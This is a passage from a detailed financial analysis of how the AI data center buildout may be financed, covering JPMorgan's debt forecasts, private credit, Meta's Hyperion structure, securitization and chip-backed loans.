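| 95% | $4.25 billion | $0.22 billion | 5% |
| 85% | $3.80 billion | $0.67 billion | 15% |
| 60% | $2.68 billion | $1.79 billion | 40% |

Any further fall leaves the building worth less than the debt, but the tenant still owes the same rent, so the subsidiary can still pay its lenders. The lenders would lose money if they had to sell the building. That would most likely happen because the tenant had failed, and the building's value would probably drop at the same time.

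A high debt ratio can therefore be safe or dangerous depending on the tenant's financial strength, so JPMorgan's average of 85 percent is hard to judge without knowing who the tenants are.

### Why $15 million of spending can add $25 million of value

JPMorgan also observed that the stock market sometimes values new capacity at much more than it costs. In Estrada's example, a developer spends $15 million on a megawatt and the developer's market value rises by $25 million.

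Borrowing greatly increases what shareholders can gain from this difference. Suppose a developer has $150 million of its own money, and each megawatt costs $15 million to build and is worth $25 million before subtracting debt.

| Loan-to-cost ratio | Capacity built | Total cost | Value | Gain for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | 10 megawatts | $150 million | $250 million | $100 million |
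| 60% | 25 megawatts | $375 million | $625 million | $250 million |
| 85% | 67 megawatts | $1 billion | $1.67 billion | $667 million |
| 95% | 200 megawatts | $3 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |

The gain is the value minus the total cost, ignoring interest. Market value normally means the value of a company's shares, which excludes its debt, so the gains in JPMorgan's example may be even larger. With gains this large, a developer with enough sites and tenants will want to borrow as much as lenders allow.

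A high valuation also reassures lenders. A loan for 85 percent of a $15 million cost is $12.75 million, which is only 51 percent of a $25 million value. The value would have to fall by almost half before the loan exceeded it, but this protects lenders only if the $25 million valuation is realistic.

Beacon Point's lease provides a rough check on the valuation of $25 million per megawatt. Discounted at the notes' interest rate of 6.129 percent, the 15 years of contracted rent would be worth about $6.1 billion when the lease begins, or $17 million per megawatt. This is well above the $12.7 million cost but far below $25 million. The tenant can renew the lease three times, for five years each. If it renewed all three times, the rent would be worth about $10 billion, or $28 million per megawatt. The $25 million valuation therefore depends on the tenant staying long after the first term, which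 rating agencies largely refuse to assume.

Hut 8's shares rose 30 percent before the market opened on the day it announced the lease, long before the project was finished. In July the same tenant signed a second $9.8 billion lease for another 352 megawatts at Beacon Point, Quartz (2026) reported. If the second phase costs as much as the first, Hut 8 will need about $4.5 billion more.

An owner may even be able to borrow back the full cost of a finished building. QTS's new loans and about $4.3 billion of older debt finance the same 493.5-megawatt group of data centers, according to KBRA. That is about $15 million of debt per megawatt, more than Beacon Point costs per megawatt to build. The comparison is approximate because QTS's buildings may have cost more and the companies may measure capacity differently. Still, a lender that valued a megawatt at $25 million could cover a $15 million cost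 by lending 60 percent of the value. The developer could then spend its original money on another site.

### Abilene and CoreWeave

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, also has project debt, but it consists of the two construction loans that J.P. Morgan arranged, which total $9.6 billion. Construction loans usually fall due soon after a project is finished. If these do, the borrower will have to replace them with long-term debt at the rates available then, and each extra percentage point would cost about $96 million a year. Hut 8 avoided this risk by fixing its interest rate until 2042.

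CoreWeave sold $5.25 billion of corporate debt in April 2026, so those investors depend on its whole business. A single late building or lost customer would hurt them less than it would hurt investors in Beacon Point. But they aren't protected by a lease with one highly rated tenant, and the $1.75 billion of ordinary notes is unsecured. If CoreWeave failed, lenders with claims on particular assets, such as its chips, would be paid from those assets first.

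The other $3.5 billion was convertible notes, which usually pay a lower interest rate because investors could gain by exchanging them for shares. They suit a company with an uncertain future because investors share in its success as well as the risk of failure. A company can borrow cheaply this way only while investors believe its shares could rise.

### The $350 billion from leveraged finance

JPMorgan expects $350 billion of the $4.1 trillion to come from high-yield bonds and from loans to companies with low credit ratings. The main borrowers are data center developers, including former bitcoin miners, and neoclouds, which are companies like CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI computing. A project's own bonds can also be high-yield. Clifford Chance says this happens when the tenant has no rating and a hyperscaler's guarantee is missing, limited, or not in effect until rent payments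 begin.

Developers and neoclouds sold $37 billion of high-yield bonds for US data centers between January and mid-October 2026, more than four times the 2025 total, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), which summarizes a Forbes article. At that pace, they would sell about $47 billion in the full year. JPMorgan's forecast averages $70 billion a year, but it also includes loans. Borrowers could therefore raise that amount if investors keep buying.

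Lenders have become much less willing to lend since June. In October one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). The average for the high-yield market was 8.41 percent, the highest in 18 months. A five-year bond that pays 9 percent interest has to fall from $100 to about $80 to yield 15 percent, so investors who bought bonds like CoreWeave's at full price could have large losses.

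The trouble extends beyond CoreWeave. Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* describes problems with a data center deal connected to Jane Street, a trading firm that spends heavily on AI computing. Investment-grade projects may be finding it easier to borrow. 金融界 reported that in August JPMorgan counted six that had already raised money and thought data center financing could pass $100 billion if most of the planned deals went ahead.

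One reason for the high yields is that neoclouds sign long leases for data centers but rent out the computing for shorter periods. Jeffrey Moerdler, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, called them "WeWork 2.0", after the company that leased offices for years at a time, sublet them on short contracts and went bankrupt. If demand falls, a neocloud can lose its customers and still owe rent.

Higher yields also reduce how much a project can borrow. The next table shows how large a loan the $441 million annual payment from the Beacon Point example would repay over 15 years at different interest rates.

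| Interest rate | Loan repaid | Share of Beacon Point's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6.129%, as on the Beacon Point notes | $4.25 billion | 95% |
| 8.41%, the average high-yield bond in October | $3.68 billion | 82% |
| 15%, as on the CoreWeave bond | $2.58 billion | 58% |

At 15 percent, the owners would have to put in about $1.9 billion instead of $224 million. Few developers of Hut 8's size could afford that. Some projects would find richer partners or a tenant with better credit, but others would not go ahead. If yields stay high, borrowing would therefore fall partly because fewer data centers would be built, and the $350 billion could be too high even if demand for computing stays strong.

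## Who would lend the remaining $1.7 trillion?

Insurers, pension funds and other institutions would probably lend most of the remaining $1.7 trillion, either through private credit funds or by buying bonds that companies sell privately. JPMorgan expects $1.4 trillion to come from alternative capital, which is mainly private credit, and $300 billion from securitizations and other structured products. JPMorgan also estimates that the hyperscalers could sell another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt, but the two totals match by coincidence.

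These are the least certain parts of the forecast. Most estimates of private credit for AI so far are close to $200 billion, and the $1.4 trillion seems to be the amount not covered by the other funding sources in JPMorgan's estimate.

### Who supplies private credit

Private credit funds usually hold their loans until the borrowers repay them. Most lock up their investors' money for four to eight years, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, so they are less exposed to sudden withdrawals than banks are. The five largest lenders have 60 to 70 percent of the market, according to *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh's slides for a March 2026 talk.

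The money in the funds comes mainly from pension plans and endowments, Stefan Hepp wrote in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* Insurers owned by private equity firms also provide a lot of it. They sell annuities, which pay customers an income for decades, and can invest the premiums in loans that are hard to resell. Individuals invest through business development companies, which are funds that lend to private companies.

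Banks compete with private credit funds but also lend to them. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites an estimate by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, that banks have given the funds about $220 billion of credit lines, including undrawn amounts. Commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion. Some of the $1.4 trillion could therefore be bank money that reaches data centers through a fund.

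Lenders are keen on data centers because each deal lets them lend a lot of money. John Medina of Moody's said direct lenders are always raising capital "and it has to go somewhere" (Joshua and Fishlow, 2025, *Credit fuels the AI boom — and fears of a bubble*).

### Why borrowers accept the higher price

Private credit funds charge AI-related companies an average spread that comes to $62 million a year on a $1 billion loan. The spread on Hut 8's Beacon Point notes would come to $16.5 million a year on the same amount. The comparison is rough because the funds measure their spread against a short-term interest rate and bond investors measure theirs against Treasuries.

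Many of these borrowers have no cheaper choice. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a project with an unfinished building, an uncertain power supply or only one tenant may be too risky for ordinary bank loans and bonds. A private lender can write terms for those risks, commit the money quickly, and renegotiate more easily if something goes wrong, because the borrower deals with a few lenders instead of hundreds of bondholders. These private loans average $169 million for AI-related companies and $90 million for others.

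These loans last only 4.7 years on average, though. A developer that spends two years on construction would collect rent for less than three years before it had to repay or replace the loan.

Hyperscalers can borrow cheaply in the bond market. They use private lenders mainly so that a separate vehicle can carry the debt, as in Meta's Hyperion project.

### How far lending would have to grow

JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion averages $280 billion a year over five years. The table compares this with other estimates, some of which measure new lending and some the total that borrowers owe.

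| Source of estimate | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Loans by private credit funds to AI-related companies, outstanding | Over $200 billion |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | New loans of this kind in 2025 | Over $40 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Private credit involved in data centers, early 2026 | $200–250 billion |
| UBS, August 2025 | Private credit funding of AI | About $50 billion a quarter |
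| Morgan Stanley, August 2025 | Private credit for hyperscalers' computing needs, 2025–2028 | $800 billion |
| JPMorgan, June 2026 | Alternative capital through 2030 | $1.4 trillion |

How ambitious the forecast looks depends on what counts as private credit. Annual lending would have to rise sevenfold from the $40 billion that private credit funds lent in 2025, but only 40 percent from the UBS figure, which is equivalent to $200 billion a year. The UBS figure probably includes large purchases by insurers and asset managers that don't pass through a private credit fund.

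The funds alone would struggle to supply $1.4 trillion. They manage about $2.2 trillion, according to the estimate that Aldasoro and colleagues use. If that doubled by 2030, which would take growth of about 15 percent a year, the funds would have to put almost two-thirds of the new money into AI infrastructure. Loans to AI companies now make up about 5 percent of the average fund's lending, and pension plans that invest in these funds to spread their risks would be unlikely to accept so much lending to one industry.

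Aldasoro and colleagues projected that private credit funds would have $300 billion to $600 billion of AI loans outstanding by 2030. The top of that range is less than half of JPMorgan's figure, but they also expected a smaller building boom than JPMorgan did, with annual US data center spending rising by $100 billion to $225 billion over five years.

Morgan Stanley's estimate of $800 billion, which Van Nieuwerburgh cites, averages $200 billion a year and lends more support to JPMorgan's. But in the same forecast, Morgan Stanley expected companies to raise only $200 billion of corporate debt from 2025 through 2028, and the hyperscalers passed that total within two years. They borrowed much more in the public bond market than Morgan Stanley expected, which could leave less for private lenders to finance.

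*史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, 许's report on a podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh, puts the debt already issued through off-balance-sheet and similar structures at $1.4 trillion, with banks holding about half. Hepp found only about $545 billion outside the hyperscalers' own bonds: $250 billion of project finance, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion of loans secured on chips and other assets. The podcast figure may include debt unrelated to AI. Hepp's private credit figure is his own estimate, since nobody publishes a full count.

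A lack of financing has not held up construction so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used the AI developer Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power for leading AI models. Yields on riskier AI debt rose sharply after it was published.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the best-documented example of a hyperscaler using private lenders. Meta began building the 2-gigawatt campus in December 2024 as its only owner. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture and sold 80 percent to funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm. Meta kept 20 percent and still manages construction.

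Meta (2025) put the cost of the buildings, power and cooling at about $27 billion, excluding chips. Blue Owl funds own 80 percent and pay $21.6 billion of that, and Meta pays the other $5.4 billion. The funds put in about $7 billion of cash at the start, and Meta took out about $3 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh prices the 80 percent stake at $2.5 billion, probably because he counts only Blue Owl's equity, and much of the $7 billion was borrowed.

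A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds that pay 6.58 percent and mature in 2049. That is more than Blue Owl's share of the construction cost, probably because interest on the bonds is about $1.8 billion a year and Meta pays no rent until 2029. The debt equals 90 percent of the $30.4 billion in assets. Meta's own debt was 25 percent of its capital at the end of 2025, with equity measured at book value.

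The bond manager PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds, about two-thirds of the total. Beignet sold them privately to large institutions, so they are not in the main bond indices and Beignet doesn't have to file annual financial reports with the US securities regulator. S&P rated them A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

JPMorgan could have counted deals like Hyperion under either investment-grade bonds or alternative capital, because Hyperion has investment-grade bonds, private buyers and a private credit firm as majority owner. If such deals count as alternative capital, about 51 of Hyperion's size would supply the whole $1.4 trillion.

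### What Meta leases and guarantees

Meta will be the only tenant. It can rent the campus for 20 years, in five four-year periods, and can leave parts of it at the end of any period. Meta reports that rent for the first four years is $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Four-year periods suit Meta because a generation of AI chips lasts about that long, but no lender would normally buy a 24-year bond backed by a four-year lease.

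Meta solved this with a residual value guarantee, a promise to compensate the venture if Meta leaves and the property is worth less than a guaranteed amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. For example, if Meta left in 2033 with the guaranteed amount at $25 billion and the campus worth only $15 billion, it would owe up to $10 billion. Together with the $15 billion from a sale, this would give the venture enough to repay its lenders. The guarantee lasts 16 years, which covers all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew.

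Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that Meta's guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. They were in effect lending against Meta's credit, with the building as extra protection. They still depend on the rent arriving on time, because the project's income would be only about 1.15 times its debt payments, according to 许.

### What appears on Meta's balance sheet

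Very little of this appears on Meta's balance sheet. The table gives the position on 31 March 2026.

| Item | Amount | On Meta's balance sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 20 percent stake | $2.37 billion | Yes |
| Beignet's bonds | $27.3 billion | No |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | Not until the leases begin in 2029 |
| Residual value guarantee | Up to about $28 billion | No |

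Meta says in the notes to its accounts that it could lose at most $45.99 billion on the venture. That figure consists of the stake, the rent and the guarantee, plus about $3.3 billion that Meta apparently still has to pay toward construction.

US accounting rules require a company to include a vehicle like this in its accounts if the company controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and has a significant financial interest in them. Meta builds and manages the campus, but it judged that the most important decisions would be about finding new tenants or selling the property, which it doesn't control. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, singled this out as an especially complex judgment, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). This warns readers that much depends on the judgment, but doesn't mean the auditor thought it was wrong.

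The rules on leases and guarantees leave out the rest. A tenant counts rent from later periods only if it is reasonably certain to renew, and it records a guarantee like Meta's only if it will probably have to pay. Meta says it meets neither condition. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum", because Meta must either renew or leave and risk having to pay under the guarantee, yet it records neither obligation. S&P also left out both when it calculated Meta's debt.

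His argument is strong but slightly overstated. If data centers are still scarce in 2033, the campus could be worth more than the guaranteed value, and Meta could leave without owing anything. Meta would have to pay the missing liability mainly if demand for data centers is weak, and it would then have less income to pay it.

Other hyperscalers, like Meta, have large commitments off their balance sheets. Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments in early 2026, of which $660 billion were not on their balance sheets. 硅谷101's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026), a Chinese analysis of company filings, reports that by August five hyperscalers had signed but not yet recorded $831 billion of leases. Most of these are ordinary leases on unfinished buildings, without a guarantee like Hyperion's.

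### Was it worth the cost?

Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that Beignet pays 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, or $5.7 billion over the life of the debt. Meta bears this cost through its rent. The bonds' price soon rose from $100 to $110, which gave PIMCO a paper gain of about $2 billion and suggests that lenders would have accepted a lower rate.

He thinks Meta paid extra to protect its share price. Investors value Meta like a software company, which needs few physical assets, and might pay less for its shares if it looked more like a utility. Meta was worth about $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so keeping its shares 0.35 percent higher would be worth $5.7 billion. But shareholders can read about Hyperion in the notes to Meta's accounts, and it is hard to know whether the structure has affected the share price.

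Meta has since both repeated the structure and moved away from it. In July 2026, a vehicle for its 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, raised $12.5 billion at a higher interest rate than Hyperion's, according to Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026). *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, led the sale and that its funds would own 80 percent.

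In the same month, Meta said it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts and own the new part alone, according to 财联社's *贝莱德拟发逾120亿美元债券 为Meta得州数据中心提供融资* (2026). Development costs are expected to reach $50 billion. If hyperscalers own more of their sites, they will need more corporate bonds or cash and less alternative capital.

### How securitization turns rent into bonds

Securitization usually begins with finished data centers that already have tenants. The owner transfers the buildings, or the loans secured on them, to a special-purpose vehicle. The vehicle sells several classes of bonds and passes the money to the owner, who can use it to repay construction loans or start another project. The vehicle then collects the rent and uses it to pay running costs, senior bondholders and junior bondholders, in that order. The owner keeps whatever is left.

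Suppose a group of data centers earns $100 million a year after running costs. The vehicle has sold $800 million of senior bonds at 5 percent and $200 million of junior bonds at 8 percent, so each year it owes $40 million of interest on the senior bonds and $16 million on the junior bonds. The table leaves out repayments of principal.

| Annual income | Senior bondholders | Junior bondholders | Owner |
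|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $40 million | $16 million | $44 million |
| $50 million | $40 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| $35 million | $35 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Income can fall by 60 percent before the senior bondholders miss any interest, so rating agencies can rate their bonds higher than the junior ones. An insurer that wants safety can buy the senior bonds, and a fund that wants a higher return can buy the junior ones.

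The two main types of securitized debt are commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are secured on buildings, and asset-backed securities, which are secured on other claims, such as lease payments or chips. *Data Centers*, Markus' Academy's summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's talk, notes that the mortgage-backed securities often have a single borrower and a single tenant. A pool of thousands of home loans is safer than any one of them because most households keep paying when a few default. Bondholders who rely on one tenant lack that protection, so the senior bonds are safe only if the tenant is financially sound or the building is easy to rent again.

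JPMorgan's $300 billion averages $60 billion a year, which by Hepp's count is about as much as all existing infrastructure and asset-backed securities for AI. 硅谷101 reported that securities backed by data center leases had grown from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $40 billion, but did not make clear whether these figures are annual sales or the total outstanding. To reach $60 billion a year, sales would need to rise by half if the $40 billion is annual, and by much more if it is the total.

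Mortgage-backed bonds are another source of lending. JPMorgan counted $15.6 billion of them issued for AI infrastructure in 2025 by August, 30 percent more than in all of 2024. The supply of buildings that could back these bonds should grow as data centers now under construction are finished.

Securitization could also help private credit funds lend more than their size suggests. A fund that lends $1 billion for construction can get its money back when the owner securitizes the finished building, and then lend it again. A fund that made two such loans by 2030 would finance $2 billion of construction with $1 billion. But investors in the securitizations would then have to hold the debt, so the total that somebody has to lend would not fall.

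### Loans secured on chips

Chips make up most of the cost of an AI campus, but hyperscalers have mainly bought them with cash and borrowed for the buildings. Lenders are now starting to finance chips as well. Typically, a special-purpose vehicle borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to a company that needs computing power. The lease payments repay the loan, and if they stop, the lenders can take and sell the chips.

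BCLP's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a law firm's note, describes three possible sources of repayment: customers who commit to pay for a fixed amount of computing whether or not they use it, a pool of leases and resale proceeds, and a company with good credit that guarantees the debt.

Chip loans have to be short because chips lose value quickly. Faster chips arrive every two or three years and do more work with the same electricity. A building can house several generations of chips if its power and cooling are adequate, but Van Nieuwerburgh gives the chips themselves a useful life of four to six years. Airlines have long financed aircraft through similar leases, but he considers the comparison imperfect because aircraft last longer and their value depends less on new technology.

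A $1 billion chip loan at 5.9 percent, repaid in equal installments over four years, would require payments of about $288 million a year. If Hut 8 repaid the Beacon Point notes in equal installments over 15 years, it would pay about $104 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed. The next table shows the chip loan, secured by $1.25 billion of chips, under two assumptions about how fast the chips lose value.

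| End of year | Loan still owed | Value if chips lose 30% a year | Value if chips lose 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $771 million | $875 million | $750 million |
| 2 | $529 million | $613 million | $450 million |
| 3 | $272 million | $429 million | $270 million |
| 4 | Nothing | $300 million | $162 million |

If the chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, they remain worth more than the loan throughout. At 40 percent, they are worth less than the loan for the first three years, with a shortfall of $79 million at the end of the second.

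Nobody has good data on which rate is closer. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* points out that companies rarely publish what they pay to rent GPUs, and that no active market gives a reliable guide to what used ones will be worth. SemiAnalysis sells its own index of rental prices, so it has an interest in saying this, but Hepp also writes that nobody yet knows what a used GPU is worth. Oracle has rented out four-year-old chips at higher prices, which is encouraging, but it did so during a shortage.

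SemiAnalysis reports that most banks want an investment-grade customer or guarantor before they will lend, and that private lenders made most of the early loans to large neoclouds. According to 硅谷101, the interest rate on GPU loans has fallen from 15 percent to 5.9 percent. Stronger guarantees probably explain some of that fall, since investors were demanding 15 percent on a CoreWeave bond as recently as October.

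### Guarantees from chipmakers

According to Hepp, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle in June 2026 to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, which keeps the debt off Anthropic's books. Broadcom, which makes the chips, promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the vehicle owes. The deal was as large as the total that Hepp found specialist computing companies had borrowed against chips and other assets.

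Broadcom's guarantee let the vehicle borrow from senior lenders at close to Broadcom's own investment-grade rate. Junior lenders rely on the value of the chips. Hepp objects that Broadcom earns its money from building AI chips, so its guarantee would be weakest when lenders needed to call on it.

Nvidia offers similar support. In September 2025 it signed a $6.3 billion deal to buy, through early 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell. In August 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a plan with six financial institutions to attract more than $500 billion of outside capital, and Nvidia will support the resale value of the chips. If all of that capital were debt and arrived by 2030, it would equal more than a third of the alternative capital in JPMorgan's estimate.

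### Could chip-backed lending reach trillions of dollars?

In August, JPMorgan's strategists called chip-backed financing the next stage of AI funding and said it might eventually reach trillions of dollars, 金融界 reported. The Chinese report gives the date for this as the end of the century, which may be a mistranslation of "end of the decade", since JPMorgan's other forecasts for AI spending end in 2030 or 2031. The report doesn't explain how the strategists arrived at the figure, but their other forecasts suggest a reason. If chips account for 50 to 60 percent of the $5.5 trillion, companies will spend roughly $3 trillion on them. Hyperscalers can no longer pay for everything from cash flow, and chips are by far the largest group of assets that few of them have borrowed against.

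Even $2 trillion of chip-backed debt by 2030 would require borrowing about two-thirds of the cost of all AI chips bought by then. It would also exceed the $1.7 trillion that the June forecast assigned to alternative capital and structured products, which must also pay for buildings. Some chip-backed debt could come from the $2.1 trillion of investment-grade bonds. JPMorgan may also have counted loans that replace earlier loans, or it may have expected more debt than it did in June. If none of these explanations applies, trillions of dollars of chip-backed debt by 2030 would be hard to fit into the $4.1 trillion. The two forecasts don't conflict if the strategists meant a much later date.

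Several hundred billion dollars by 2030 is easier to believe, given the Anthropic deal and Nvidia's plan. Borrowers repay these loans quickly, so lenders could lend the same money again. A lender that receives $288 million a year on a $1 billion chip loan can put most of it into the next generation of chips.

### Governments

Hamid's team suggested in November 2025 that governments might supply some of the money, but little seems to have come of that so far. The June breakdown, as 金融界 reported it, had no separate line for governments.

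The public support that Van Nieuwerburgh describes comes from US states and local authorities, often as an exemption from sales tax on data center equipment. This support lowers a project's cost but isn't a loan. At a sales tax rate of 6 percent, for example, a developer would save $60 million on $1 billion of chips.

The federal government could also buy shares in AI companies, which the Congressional Research Service examines in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. Because this would be equity, it would reduce the amount companies need to borrow rather than supply part of the remaining debt. A government guarantee would do more for private lending, because insurers and pension funds could then lend to projects without a highly rated tenant.

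## How does the estimate compare with later and rival forecasts?

JPMorgan raised its spending forecast to $7 trillion in late November 2026, but the new forecast still implies that companies will borrow about $4.1 trillion. Other banks' spending forecasts are mostly close to JPMorgan's for the same years and companies, though they differ more after 2027. Few of these banks estimate debt. Morgan Stanley, which published a full breakdown in 2025, expected companies to borrow only about 40 percent of the cost.

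### JPMorgan's November 2026 revision

Hamid and Rosenbaum now expect the industry to build 151 gigawatts of data centers from 2027 to 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, 东方财富网 reported. They expect AI to need $2.9 trillion of equity in that period, counting as equity the cash that companies generate themselves, which would make up most of it. Subtracting the $2.9 trillion from the total leaves $4.1 trillion for debt.

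| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through 2030 | 2027–2031 |
| Total cost | $5.5 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Companies' own cash and new equity | $1.4 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Debt | $4.1 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Debt as share of total | 75% | 59% |

Press accounts of the November note give no debt total, so the second $4.1 trillion is calculated by subtraction. If JPMorgan rounded both figures to the nearest $100 billion, the exact remainder is between $4.0 trillion and $4.2 trillion.

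The two forecasts cover different years, which accounts for about half of the increase in projected spending. JPMorgan expects AI-related capex to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, which implies a little over $700 billion in 2026. If spending then stays at $1.4 trillion a year, the total for 2026 to 2030 is about $6.3 trillion, or $0.8 trillion more than the bank forecast in June, assuming the June forecast started in 2026. The other $0.7 trillion of the increase comes from replacing 2026, when spending is lower, with 2031.

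Compared over the same years, the debt forecast may have fallen slightly. Borrowing $4.1 trillion over five years averages $820 billion a year, or about $3.3 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Adding Morgan Stanley's forecast of about $570 billion for 2026 gives about $3.9 trillion for 2026 to 2030, compared with $4.1 trillion in June. This combines two banks' figures and assumes even borrowing after 2026, so the difference is too small to mean much. The forecast for the companies' own contribution rose much more, from $1.4 trillion to about $2.4 trillion over the same years.

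### What the revision implies about debt markets

JPMorgan's view that debt markets are nearing their capacity, reported by 中财网, changes who fills the funding gap. In the June estimate, private lenders had to supply whatever the other sources did not. Under the same method in November, with the other sources unchanged, the extra $1.5 trillion would have more than doubled the $1.4 trillion expected from alternative capital. JPMorgan instead assigned the whole increase to the companies, which suggests that its strategists doubt private lenders could supply that much.

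JPMorgan probably means by "capacity" that lending can't grow as fast as construction. If debt had covered 75 percent of the cost, $7 trillion of construction would have required about $5.2 trillion of debt, or more than $1 trillion a year. "Capacity" can't mean that lending has stopped growing, because an average of $820 billion a year is 44 percent more than Morgan Stanley's figure for 2026.

The hyperscalers should be able to provide the $2.9 trillion. Analysts expected the five companies to generate $5.5 trillion of operating cash flow over five years, according to estimates collected by the data company Visible Alpha and used in The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. JPMorgan's figure is about 53 percent of that, leaving the rest for dividends, interest and spending unrelated to AI.

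Hyperscalers could even provide considerably more, since most of them already spend all their operating cash flow on capex. If 80 percent of the $5.5 trillion went to AI infrastructure, companies would need only $2.6 trillion of debt. But some of this spending falls to developers, who receive the hyperscalers' cash only after they build. A developer building a data center for Microsoft has to pay for it now, while Microsoft pays rent over about 15 years. Unless hyperscalers build more sites themselves or pay in advance, developers will keep borrowing even if their tenants have plenty of money.

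### The forecast for 2027

JPMorgan's figures for 2027 give the clearest view of how it now expects companies to raise the money.

| Source of money in 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | $450 billion |
| Leveraged finance | $65 billion |
| Securitizations | $25–35 billion |
| **Sum of these three** | **$540–550 billion** |
| Remainder: own cash, new equity and private credit | $850–860 billion |
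| **AI-related capex** | **$1.4 trillion** |

If companies put in a fifth of the $2.9 trillion that year, or $580 billion, private credit would have to supply about $275 billion. That is almost the same as the $280 billion a year in the June forecast, so the revision reduces JPMorgan's reliance on private lenders only as a share of the total. It is also well above most estimates of what those lenders now provide.

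JPMorgan now expects securitizations in 2027 to be about half the $60 billion a year that its June forecast averaged. The bank may have become less optimistic about them, or it may expect most of the growth later, when more buildings are finished.

Spending almost doubles in 2027, but sales of investment-grade bonds rise only 22 percent, from $368 billion to $450 billion. Comparing borrowing and spending in the same year is a bit misleading, though, because data centers take years to build and developers raise money in advance. Much of the money raised in 2027 will pay for construction in 2028.

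Jackson and Liu, on a separate team at the bank's investment arm, expect less growth. They estimated that hyperscalers would sell $279 billion of bonds in 2026 and $220 billion to $300 billion in 2027. For JPMorgan's 2027 estimate of $450 billion to also be right, other companies and data center projects would have to sell $150 billion to $230 billion that year, compared with about $90 billion in 2026. That is possible if many more projects sell bonds, but the two teams may just disagree about how much hyperscalers will borrow.

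### A plateau from 2028

JPMorgan expects growth in quarterly capex to slow sharply by early 2028 and possibly stop. The totals fit this, since five years at $1.4 trillion a year make $7 trillion. The match may be partly luck, because spending will presumably rise during 2027. If it then levels off at December's rate, it will be above $1.4 trillion a year, and the five-year total will exceed $7 trillion.

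中财网 reported that a plateau would make bond supply more predictable. That should please the investors who complained in 2026 about large bond sales at short notice. But the strategists also thought flat spending could unsettle investors, and found it hard to predict how markets would react if companies stopped raising their spending plans each quarter.

Other forecasters also expect a slowdown, though they disagree about its size. 东方财富网 reported that Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' capital spending to fall to 12 percent in 2028. Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to shrink by about 10 percent that year. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise fastest relative to the economy in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Bank of America seems to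 be an exception. It predicts that data center spending will more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to a headline by Mark on an investment blog, which is weak evidence of what the bank's analysts wrote.

The next table shows how the debt needed changes with each forecast. Each row starts from JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion of spending in 2027, applies one forecast for 2028, and holds spending at the 2028 level through 2031. The companies' own contribution stays at $2.9 trillion.

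| View of 2028 | Spending in 2028 | Total, 2027–2031 | Debt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics: 10% fall | $1.26 trillion | $6.4 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| JPMorgan: no growth | $1.4 trillion | $7.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley: 12% growth | $1.57 trillion | $7.7 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| Bank of America: $2.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $6.9 trillion |

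None of these firms published the debt figures. The comparison is also imperfect because Morgan Stanley's growth rate covers only cloud companies and Bank of America may count data centers that have little to do with AI. Still, a 10% change in spending from 2028 onward changes the debt needed by more than $500 billion, unless companies adjust how much of their own cash they use.

Some large technology companies in Asia have already become more cautious. The Chinese company Alibaba said it might lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide, and its rival Tencent is considering how to get more out of its AI spending in 2028.

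### Rival forecasts

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is the largest. In a September 2026 paper, he calculated that the AI buildout would require about $10.3 trillion in the United States alone from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of the country's economic output each year. By his comparison, that is a larger share than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications took during their building booms.

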